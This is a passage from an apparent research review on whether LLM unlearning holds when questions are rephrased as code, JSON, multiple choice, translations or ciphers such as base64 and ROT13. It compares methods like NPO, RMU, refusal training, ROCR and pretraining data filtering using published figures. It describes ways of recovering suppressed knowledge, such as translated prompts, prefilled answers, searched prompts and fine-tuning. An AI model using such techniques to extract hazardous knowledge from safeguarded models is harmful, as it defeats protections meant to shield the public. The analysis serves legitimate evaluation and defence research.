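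Since steering does not change the weights, the knowledge was certainly still there, and the change of framing may well have recovered some of it. But 42% is higher than the base model scored on the original questions. Steering cannot have added knowledge about cybersecurity, so the rewriting may have made some questions easier. The comparison does not include the base model's score on the rewritten questions, so the size of any recovery is unknown.

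## Does posing the question as code, structured data or another task bring knowledge back?

A request for the Challenger fact as a JSON record no longer looks like a question, but it still contains the word "Challenger". ROT13 hides the name, but the text is still a question once the model decodes it. If unlearning only taught the model to react to the name, the model should react to the JSON record too, and only the cipher could avoid this. If unlearning taught the model to decline questions, the JSON record may be enough to get the old answer.

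A questioner can also change the format to ask for the fact through tokens that methods such as NPO did not train the model to avoid. For example, a line of code can test whether `breakup_seconds > 60`, which evaluates to `True`.

| Task | Name readable | Answer in its usual tokens | Looks like a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| JSON record with an empty field | Yes | Yes | No |
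| Line of code that gives true or false | Yes | No | No |
| Multiple choice, with a letter as the answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plain question, with the answer spelled letter by letter | Yes | No | Yes |
| ROT13 question, with a plain answer | No | Yes | Only after decoding |

Format shifts keep the words readable, so they work on small models that can't read base64 or ciphers. But a model that doesn't reveal a fact in any readable format might still reveal it when asked in a cipher, because the readable prompts all contain the name, which can trigger suppression.

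### Four ways to ask about the same people

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, use the term "form-dependent bias" for forgetting that depends on how the training examples were written. To measure it, they built a benchmark called ORT around 200 famous people, with four kinds of task:

- Direct questions ask for a fact, such as what Stephen King does for a living.
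- Gap-filling tasks give a sentence to finish, such as "Stephen Edwin King (born September 21, 1947) is an American …".
- Multiple-choice questions cover the same facts as the gap-filling tasks, but the model answers with a letter.
- Spelling tasks repeat the direct questions and ask for the answer one character at a time, which forces the model to use different tokens.

Ye and colleagues applied four unlearning methods to two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They used running text about each person for gradient ascent and NPO, and question-and-answer pairs for refusal training and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer a refusal to the old answer.

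They scored each model by the probability it gave to the correct answer. The table shows how far that probability fell below the base model's on Llama's forget questions, with the fall on retain questions in brackets.

| Method | Direct question | Gap-filling | Multiple choice | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% (8%) | 49% (21%) | 20% (8%) | 15% (4%) |
| NPO | 47% (6%) | 53% (21%) | 20% (7%) | 17% (5%) |
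| Refusal training | 58% (48%) | 34% (29%) | 6% (5%) | 19% (14%) |
| DPO | 49% (33%) | 27% (20%) | 4% (1%) | 12% (6%) |

Refusal training lowered the probability of the right answer from 46.1% to 19.3% on direct questions (a relative fall of 58%), but only from 71.5% to 67.4% on multiple choice (6%).

Refusal training and DPO worked best on direct questions, the form used in their training. But the figures in brackets show that much of this success came from declining questions about anyone. After refusal training, the probability of the right answer fell almost as much for people the model should have remembered as for those it should have forgotten. On general tests, both methods clearly lowered scores on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answers, but hardly affected scores on two multiple-choice tests. The models seem to have learned to decline open questions more than to forget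 particular people.

Gradient ascent and NPO did about as well on gap-filling as on direct questions, presumably because their training used running text rather than one kind of task. They did much worse when the answer needed different tokens. Some of the fall in probability on forget questions comes from general damage to the model. A tester can correct for this by dividing the share of probability left on forget questions by the share left on retain questions. For gradient ascent on Llama, this leaves a fall of 37% on direct questions, 35% on gap-filling, 13% on multiple choice and 11% on spelling.

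The spelling task is the closest of the four to an encoded reply. The question is in plain English and the fact is the same, but the answer is not made up of the tokens that training made improbable. The Llama result suggests that gradient ascent and NPO mostly suppressed the usual tokens. If so, a reply in base64 might avoid the suppression too.

The Mistral result neither confirms nor contradicts this. Gradient ascent lowered the probability of the spelled-out answer by 55% on forget questions, a larger drop than on direct questions, but also by 42% on retain questions. NPO lowered it by 80% and 72%, respectively. Unlearning had damaged Mistral's ability to spell out any answer, so the test can't show whether the forgotten facts were still there.

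ORT has no retrained model either, so it is unclear how low these probabilities would be if the knowledge were absent. A model never trained on text about Stephen King would still give "author" some probability after "is an American".

### Completing a text

Rewriting questions as passages to complete can reverse the assessment of an unlearning method. In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) tested a three-billion-parameter Llama model on the Harry Potter books and on general knowledge, first with questions and then with the same questions rewritten as text to complete. The scores below measure word overlap with the correct answer (ROUGE-L) from 0 to 100.

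| Model | Potter questions | General questions | Potter completions | General completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.1 | 84.3 | 26.5 | 65.8 |
| SimNPO | 17.6 | 43.1 | 31.3 | 64.7 |
| Refusal training | 31.0 | 75.3 | 35.7 | 70.4 |
| FLAT | 0.5 | 58.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| DUET | 4.3 | 78.3 | 7.1 | 55.3 |

SimNPO is a version of NPO that does not compare the model with its base model during training. It seemed to have removed nearly half of the Potter knowledge when the model was tested with questions. On completions, however, the model scored higher than the base model, so at first sight the change of format recovered everything.

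The general-knowledge scores suggest another explanation. The SimNPO model also lost about half of its score on general questions, but almost nothing on general completions. It had become worse at answering questions of any kind, so it may not have specifically forgotten Harry Potter, and the completions may have had no such forgetting to undo. Refusal training had barely worked on the questions.

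A format shift can also reveal damage to a model's general performance. A model trained with FLAT, which pushes it towards a stock reply, had Potter scores close to zero in both formats. It scored 58.3 on general questions but only 2.0 on general completions, where the base model scored 65.8, so a test that used only questions would have missed most of the damage.

DUET, the method that Zhong and colleagues propose, kept most of its effect in the new format. It trains the model to imitate a copy of itself prompted to act as if it had never known the books. Its Potter score was 13% of the base model's on questions and 27% on completions, which suggests that the forgetting was somewhat weaker in the new format. A second version, trained on statements instead of questions, scored 1.6 on the Potter completions, or 6% of the base model's score.

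NPO showed the opposite pattern from SimNPO, scoring 4.8 on Potter completions and 21.6 to 30.2 on Potter questions, depending on the training data. One would expect a model trained against passages of the books to show stronger forgetting on completions. However, Zhong and colleagues trained four versions of NPO, two of them on question-and-answer pairs, and do not identify which one they tested on completions.

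Joshi, Saha and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations* that researchers need several data formats to measure unlearning reliably. Their test suite, ReLU, converts the TOFU data set about invented authors into five formats. One is the cloze test, in which the model fills a gap in a sentence.

*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used ReLU to test six methods of making a Llama model forget ten of the authors. On forget questions, no method left the missing text with a probability above 0.5%. But most methods also failed on retain questions, which cover authors the model should have remembered. With NPO, the missing text had a probability of 0.5% on forget questions and 1.7% on retain questions. With RMU, the figures were 0.1% and 0.6%.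 These models could hardly fill the gaps even where they should have known the answer, so the test had little chance of detecting recovered knowledge.

The result is more informative for NSRU, the method Ju and colleagues propose. It trains the model to give a prepared safe reply, and part of its loss is plain gradient ascent, which pushes the old answer's probability down without limit. The missing text had a probability of 8.8% on retain questions, about 6,000 times as high as on forget questions, so the suppression clearly extended to gap-filling. But because gradient ascent can push the probability so low, a very low score is not evidence of removal.

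### Choosing from options

In ORT, multiple choice made forgetting look weaker partly because a model can guess the answer. Assuming four options per question, a model without the knowledge would give the right letter a probability of about 25%, not zero. Gradient ascent lowered this probability on Llama from 71.5% to 57.2%, which is 31% of the way to 25%. The published fall of 20% is measured against zero. Refusal training lowered the probability only 9% of the way to 25%. The difference between formats is therefore smaller than it first appears for gradient ascent, but still very large for refusal training.

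The way a tester reads off the answer matters as well. Feng and colleagues describe two rules for a four-choice question:

Letter rule: choose the letter ℓ with the highest P(ℓ | question and options)

Text rule: choose the option a with the highest (1/|a|) · log P(a | question)

Here |a| is the number of tokens in the option, and dividing by it stops short options from having an advantage. Further training restored the biology scores of unlearned models to about the base model's level under the letter rule, but not under the text rule, particularly for models unlearned with NPO.

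A prompt found by search produced a similar difference. With it, an unlearned model chose the right letter for 53.9% of the WMDP biology questions. When Feng and colleagues graded the model's free-form answers instead, it scored 26.3%, little better than without the prompt. They suspect that such attacks mainly raise multiple-choice accuracy and so make the model seem to know more than it does. The prompt may also have supplied some of the answers.

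But the lower score could equally understate the model's knowledge. Recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it, so a model may pick "73 seconds" from a list and still fail to write it unaided. The 26.3% score is close to the multiple-choice guessing rate only by coincidence, since a model guessing in free writing would rarely be right. To interpret the score, a tester would need the base model's score under the same marking.

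Feng and colleagues also compared three answer formats on the first 100 questions from each subject in WMDP. For each question they searched for the shortest string of tokens that made the model give the correct answer, and counted a success if the string was short enough. They tested Zephyr-7B before unlearning and after RMU and NPO:

- When the right letter only had to beat the other three letters, both unlearned models had success rates slightly below the base model's.
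- When it had to beat every token in the vocabulary, both were far below the base model.
- When the model had to write out the answer, RMU was below the base model on biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to be above it.

NPO looks slightly effective, very effective or counterproductive depending on the format. A tendency to produce gibberish could explain the difference between the first two results. A model that is likely to produce gibberish gives all four answer letters a low probability, so the correct letter can rank first among the four but below thousands of other tokens.

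For this reason, Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers publish a cross-format leakage matrix, a table of how much forgotten information a model reveals in each format. The ORT results above already roughly form such a table. The cells would be easier to compare if each held a recovery ratio. Encodings could have their own columns, which would show whether a model that leaks in base64 also leaks in readable formats.

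ReLU includes another task with answer options, the odd-one-out test. In this kind of test, the model generally has to pick the item that does not belong in a list, such as three books by one author and a fourth by someone else. Answering requires knowledge of what connects the items, but the model never has to state it.

In the experiment by Ju and colleagues, all six unlearned models scored between 21% and 35% on this test for the authors they were meant to forget. With four items per question, guessing would give 25%. The two highest scores came from gradient ascent, with and without a retain loss. Both models had a general utility score of zero, so they are unlikely to have remembered the authors best, and differences of this size probably don't reflect knowledge. Ju and colleagues report ordinary multiple-choice scores only for retain questions, although this is one of the formats in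 which ORT found much weaker forgetting.

### What a rise of 1750% means

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that simple changes to a prompt raised an unlearned model's accuracy by up to 1750%. The largest increase was for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unlearned on WMDP texts with LLMU, a form of gradient ascent. The model got 1.0% of the cybersecurity questions right in English and 17.8% when they were translated into Farsi, a rise of about 17 percentage points. (The rounded scores give 1680%, so the published figure presumably comes from unrounded ones.) The base model scored 46.6% in English.

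The starting score is far below the guessing rate because replies that don't choose an option count as wrong. Doshi and Stickland also picked unlearned models that scored below 20%, which favoured models that often failed to choose an option. Part of any rise may therefore come from replies being better formatted, not from recovered knowledge.

They also report accuracy on only the questions that a model answered. Dividing the overall accuracy by this figure gives the share of questions answered. Here are three of their results before and after the most effective change:

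| Unlearned model and subject | Change to the prompt | Published rise | Accuracy | Share answered | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU, cybersecurity | Translation into Farsi | 1750% | 1.0% → 17.8% | 2% → 38% | 51% → 47% |
| Llama, LLMU, biology | Five chemistry examples | 238% | 11.7% → 39.6% | 20% → 62% | 57% → 64% |
| Zephyr, RMU, biology | Translation into Telugu | 207% | 9.7% → 29.8% | 25% → 96% | 39% → 31% |

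We can make the scores comparable by assuming that the model guessed on every question it left unanswered. The score then rises from about 26% to 33% in Farsi and from 28% to 31% in Telugu. The chemistry examples raise it from 32% to 49%, against 69.6% for the base model. The 238% rise is therefore much better evidence of surviving knowledge than the 1750% one. The Farsi result still suggests some recovery, because the model was right on nearly half of the questions it answered. The size of that recovery is uncertain, since Doshi and Stickland did not report how well the base model does in Farsi.

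Each of these figures is also the highest from 42 variations, 17 of them sets of worked examples and 25 of them rewordings. Jang and colleagues later used many of these too. Across twelve combinations of model, method and subject, worked examples helped most in five, translation in five and simpler vocabulary in one. No change helped in the remaining combination.

One rewording resembles code in that it replaces some of the terms in a question with variables such as X and Y, defined beforehand. It was never the most effective rewording, but the definitions still contain the original terms, so a filter on those terms could react before the model reached the question.

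### From gaps and letters to code and records

Common benchmarks provide little direct evidence about questions posed as code or structured data. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares benchmarks by task, and fourteen of them, including TOFU, WMDP and RWKU, use only short answers, multiple choice, gap-filling or text continuation. Gap-filling and multiple choice are the closest of these to code and data records.

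A JSON record with an empty field is much like a sentence with a gap, since it contains the name, requires the answer in its usual tokens and isn't worded as a question. If the ORT results for Llama carry over, a record should recover few answers after gradient ascent or NPO, which suppressed answers about as well in gaps as in direct questions. It should recover more after refusal training, whose effect on forget questions fell from 58% to 34%. The same reasoning applies to a table with an empty cell or a function that returns the missing value.

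Code that returns `True`, or the position of an item in a list, is more like multiple choice. The model has to use the fact without writing it, and training on the forget set probably did not make `True` less likely. All four unlearning methods were much less effective when Llama was asked multiple-choice questions than when it was asked directly, so this kind of code might recover more than a record would. Guessing gets a true-or-false question right half the time, so a tester needs many of them.

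These predictions are tentative, because code differs more from the forget texts than an English sentence with a gap does. That could weaken the suppression further, but it could also make the fact harder for the base model to recall. If a record uses a field name like `seconds_from_liftoff_to_breakup`, which reveals the unit and rough size of the answer, the plain question should reveal them too.

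Rewriting a question as code or structured data can also change how names are spelled, because programmers often write them in lower case or join them with underscores, as in `challenger_1986`. The RMU model that Peleg and colleagues tested produced gibberish after "Challenger" but not after "challenger", so a JSON record with the lower-case name might avoid the gibberish because of the spelling rather than the format. To separate the two effects, a tester could keep the capital letter in the record and use the lower-case name in an ordinary question.

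## Can unlearning be made to hold across encodings and formats?

### Training on more kinds of question

If forgetting depends on how the forget set phrases a fact, one remedy is to phrase the fact in more ways. Peleg and colleagues tried this on the Challenger facts with a small Llama model and two training datasets. The narrow dataset had only direct forget questions. The broad one, SUITE, added reverse questions and a wider retain set, with harmless questions that contain the word "Challenger", share the form of a forget question, or ask about the shuttle but not the disaster.

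The table shows what share of the 25 facts each unlearned model revealed.

| Method | All questions, narrow data | All questions, SUITE | Without reverse questions, narrow data | Without reverse questions, SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 16% | 4% | 12% | 4% |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 28% | 12% |
| PDU | 92% | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 80% | 68% |
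| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The drop from 96% to 12% for NPO is less impressive than it looks, because most of it comes from reverse questions, which SUITE's forget set includes and the narrow one doesn't. Indirect questions are a better guide to encodings, because neither forget set includes them. After narrow training, adding indirect questions to direct ones recovered three more facts from each of the NPO, PDU and gradient ascent models. After training on SUITE, it recovered one, two and none, respectively. Forgetting therefore carried over better to an unfamiliar kind of question, but only by one to three facts. Peleg and colleagues also tuned each method's settings on this same topic, which may favour the SUITE results.

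Using RMU more aggressively did not solve the problem. When Peleg and colleagues raised its learning rate tenfold, the share of facts revealed fell from 96% to 76%, but the model's score on a general multiple-choice test also fell, from 57.7% to 23.5%, which is about what guessing would give.

### Refusing partway through an answer

JensUn++, which trains the model to refuse in its own style, revealed the fewest facts under both kinds of training. To find that style, Peleg and colleagues asked the base model about things it could not know, such as what Abraham Lincoln ate for breakfast on 12 May 1863. They then added one word to the start of its usual reply, which for Llama gave "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information."

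The training also covers replies in which the model has already begun the old answer. For an answer of n tokens, a random number i sets how many of them come before the refusal:

P(i = 0) = 1/2

P(i) = 1/2 × (1/i) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), for i from 1 to n

If "73 seconds" is two tokens, the refusal comes directly after the question half of the time, after "73" a third of the time, and after "73 seconds" a sixth of the time. At every position before the switch, the training target is the first token of the refusal, so the model also learns not to write "73". On retain questions, the loss keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to those of the base model.

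This training should help against prompts that supply the opening words of an answer. It may not help against encoded replies, because it includes "73" as an opening but not "Nz", the first half of "NzM=", which is "73" in base64.

After Llama had unlearned all four topics in turn, the JensUn++ model revealed 3% of the facts and never produced gibberish. The JensUn model revealed 14%, and 77% of its replies to forget questions were gibberish. But JensUn++ is still a form of refusal training, and in tests by Ye and colleagues, ordinary refusal training barely affected multiple-choice answers. SUITE's forget questions require answers in words, so JensUn++ could have the same weakness.

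### Encoded copies of the forget set

Including reverse questions in the forget set mostly stopped leaks through reverse questions, so including base64 questions might stop leaks through base64. No published study appears to have tried this.

A developer could not cover every possible cipher, but would only need to cover the encodings that the model can read. Maskey and colleagues concluded that models can decode only the encodings that occur in their training data. If that is right, the developer would need to cover base64, ROT13, Morse code and a few others. The developer would have to cover more for models that can learn a new cipher from a few examples.

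Copies in an encoding that the model can't read would do little good. The model might learn to refuse certain strings, but it couldn't connect them with the Challenger. The retain set would need encoded questions too, or the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything in base64. Peleg and colleagues already pair each forget question with a retain question of the same form, so that the model has to attend to the content. This pairing improved every method they tried.

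Testing whether the forgetting generalises would require keeping some encodings out of training, for instance by unlearning with base64 and ROT13 and then asking questions in Morse code. The gain on indirect questions was small, so the gain on new encodings may be small too.

### Redirecting the concept

Ye and colleagues argue that unlearning should act on the model's concept of a person, because there are endless ways to ask about that person and all of them involve that concept. Their method, Rank-one Concept Redirection (ROCR), makes the model treat one concept as another. In their main example, the model answers questions about Stephen King as if they were about Donald Trump.

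ROCR edits a single matrix, W, in one layer. The layer multiplies W by a list of numbers, k, which reflects what the model has recognised so far, and adds the result to the activations it passes on. The edit takes three steps:

1. Run five sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model and average k at the last token of the name. Call the average k_f.
2. Average the layer's activations at the last token of "Donald Trump" in similar sentences, and subtract the activations for King. The difference, R, is what the layer must add to turn King into Trump.
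3. Change W so that k_f gives its old output plus R, while other inputs give the same output as before. To protect the other inputs, Ye and colleagues ran 100,000 Wikipedia entries through the model and confined the edit to directions that the entries do not use. P is the projection onto those directions.

The published formula for the change in W simplifies to:

ΔW = R k_fᵀ P / (1 + k_fᵀ P k_f)

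For any other input k, the layer's output therefore moves by:

R × (k_fᵀ P k) / (1 + k_fᵀ P k_f)

The fraction is largest when k closely matches k_f in the directions that P keeps, and zero when the two do not overlap there. The edit can therefore redirect an encoded question about King only if the question produces a k similar to k_f at this layer.

The whole edit takes 21 seconds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows how much the edit lowered the probability of the correct answer on forget questions, with the change on retain questions in brackets.

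| Model | Direct question | Gap-filling | Multiple choice | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −71% (−3%) | −60% (−8%) | −24% (−3%) | −29% (−2%) |
| Mistral | −59% (−7%) | −45% (−6%) | −19% (−2%) | −22% (+3%) |

In all four formats, ROCR lowered Llama's forget scores more than gradient ascent, NPO, refusal training or DPO did. But its effect depends strongly on the format. After correction for the small loss on retain questions, ROCR cut the probability of the right answer on Llama by 70% for direct questions and by 27% for spelled-out ones. On multiple choice, the probability moved 38% of the way from the base model's level to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 31% for gradient ascent.

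The facts about King are probably still in the weights, because the edit changes only what the model associates with his name. A question that describes him without naming him might still retrieve them. The edit also makes the model state falsehoods. When asked for the title of King's first novel, it answered "The Art of the Deal".

Ye and colleagues did not test ROCR on altered prompts, so how it handles ciphers is unknown. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) offers indirect evidence that a concept-level method could reach encoded text. It tests probes that detect harmful requests from a Llama model's activations, and scores them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful text above a random harmless one. On enciphered text the probes scored about 60%, close to the 50% expected by chance, because the model could not read the ciphers. After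 the model was fine-tuned to read them, the same probes scored up to 98.85% without retraining. So once a model can read a cipher, at least the broad meaning of the text appears in its activations in a form that existing probes can detect. However, telling harmful text from harmless text takes much less detail than identifying one person.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a change to the weights carries over to an encoding. It removed weights responsible for harmful output from two Qwen models and sent them 150 harmful requests in base64. The share of clearly harmful replies fell from 20.9% to 2.0% in the 14-billion-parameter model and from 17.8% to 3.1% in the larger one. The experiment tested compliance rather than knowledge, and the figures would also fall if the edit had made the models worse at reading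 base64.

ROCR's main obstacle, like RMU's, may be that the model recognises an encoded name only after the edited layer. ROCR works best in fairly shallow layers, where the change can affect all the layers that follow. Editing a deeper layer might work on encoded names but would work less well on plain questions.

### How the model first learned the fact

Forgetting may also depend on how the training text presented a fact. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) studied this with facts about invented people in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*. They use "encoding" to mean the wording of the training text, and their experiments involve no ciphers.

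They fine-tuned three open models on the facts, giving each fact either one wording or several. They then unlearned some of the facts and tested the models with new wordings. Their main score is 0.5 if the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be kept fade at the same rate, and higher if the knowledge to be forgotten fades faster. Facts learned in several wordings were as easy or easier to unlearn in 44 of 48 comparisons. These comparisons cover only 24 set-ups, each scored in two ways, and the average gain on the main score was small, at about 0.03.

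The arrangement of the text mattered more. When a passage mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, most scores were close to 0.5, so unlearning removed both at about the same rate. Giving each fact its own sentence within the passage raised the scores by 0.09 to 0.14.

A well-known fact such as the 73 seconds appears online in many wordings, which should make it easier to unlearn, but usually in passages that also contain facts worth keeping, which should make it harder. Developers have little control over the wordings or the passages, although they could rewrite text that they add later by fine-tuning.

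### Testing for removal

Results for fine-tuned facts may not hold for facts from the original training, as Deeb and Roger (2024) found in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They define removal using a question with two possible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If Y is the true answer, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, removal means that the unlearned weights carry no information about Y:

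I(U(θ), Y) = 0

To test for this, they took a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of 20th-century events, and split it into five parts. They unlearned all five parts and then trained the model on four of them. The four parts reveal nothing about the fifth, so if the model can answer questions on the fifth part again, the knowledge must have been in the weights all along. Their recovery rate is:

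Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the fifth part / accuracy of the base model on the fifth part

Both models first get the same extra training. For facts from the original training, the rate was at least 88% with RMU, with gradient ascent plus a retain loss, and with training on wrong answers. This rate does not subtract chance accuracy, so it is somewhat higher than the recovery ratio used earlier. If the base model scored 80% on four-choice questions, a rate of 88% would correspond to a recovery ratio of 0.83.

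For invented birthdays that the model had learned by fine-tuning, the rate stayed high with RMU but was below 35% with the other two methods. As a check on the test, a model that had never seen the birthdays was trained on four of the five parts. It reached at most 31.2% on the fifth, so the extra training taught it little about the remaining birthdays.

RMU withstood filler text and translated questions in experiments by Jang and colleagues. Such resistance does not establish that the knowledge was removed, because in Deeb and Roger's test most of the knowledge came back without the model seeing the missing answers again. A newer method, *BLADE* (2026), resisted reworded questions, jailbreaks and prompts found by automated search on TOFU, but became less effective after further training on the forget data. That result is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than Deeb and Roger's, since such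 training can teach the facts again.

A low recovery rate would not prove that the facts were removed either. Deeb and Roger note that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not bring back the others.

### Training without the knowledge

The surest way to keep a model from learning a fact is to remove the relevant text before training. A model that never learned the fact cannot recall it, even if it perfectly decodes a question about it.

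O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance*, training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a classifier late in training to readmit harmless documents that the list had caught.

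O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject, more than ten times as much as the unlearning-style safeguards they used for comparison. Fine-tuning is a harsher test than a cipher because it changes the weights and also teaches the subject. If fine-tuning recovers little, the weights probably held little that encoded questions could recover. Testing the filtered models with encoded questions would still be worthwhile, because a filter can miss documents. For example, a filter that uses a list of terms in ordinary spelling would miss a document in ROT13.

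In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), the advantage of filtering over RMU increased with model size. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing a filter that removed individual tokens took 13 times as many tokens of fine-tuning as undoing RMU, while undoing a filter that removed whole documents took only 1.5 times as many.

*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with active suppression of the subject during the original training, which made the subject substantially harder to teach by fine-tuning than filtering alone did. The suppression may matter less for encoded questions, since putting a question into a cipher does not teach the model anything.

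Filtering has to happen before training, so it cannot help when someone later asks for a finished model to forget them. It also does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous facts when a search tool supplied them.

### The cost to nearby knowledge

Making a model forget more thoroughly can also damage harmless knowledge close to the topic. SUITE measures this with questions such as what year Challenger first flew. After unlearning with the narrow data, Llama's score on these questions fell from 44% to 0% with four of the six methods, including JensUn++, to 16% with NPO and to 12% with PDU.

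SUITE's retain set includes other questions of this kind, which reduces the damage but does not prevent it. The table shows scores for three topics after the models had unlearned all four in turn. It omits the Salem witch trials because that topic has no questions this close.

| Method | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.0% | 38.7% |
| JensUn++ | 38.7% | 29.3% |
| PDU | 30.7% | 18.7% |
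| JensUn | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| NPO | 24.0% | 25.3% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 17.3% | 12.0% |

JensUn++ lowered Llama's score by about an eighth and Ministral's by about a quarter. Gradient ascent lowered both models' scores by more than half. On Ministral, gradient ascent left only 6% of the forget facts recoverable, which would look like a success in a test that left out questions about the shuttle's other flights.

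Broader training data did not generally make this trade-off worse. When Peleg and colleagues replaced the narrow Challenger data with SUITE, the average score across all types of retain question rose for every method except NPO, which lost one point. For gradient ascent it nearly doubled, from 23.8% to 45.2%, because the retain set had grown along with the forget set. If encoded forget questions were added without encoded retain questions, the model would not have that protection and might fail to answer harmless questions about the shuttle in base64.
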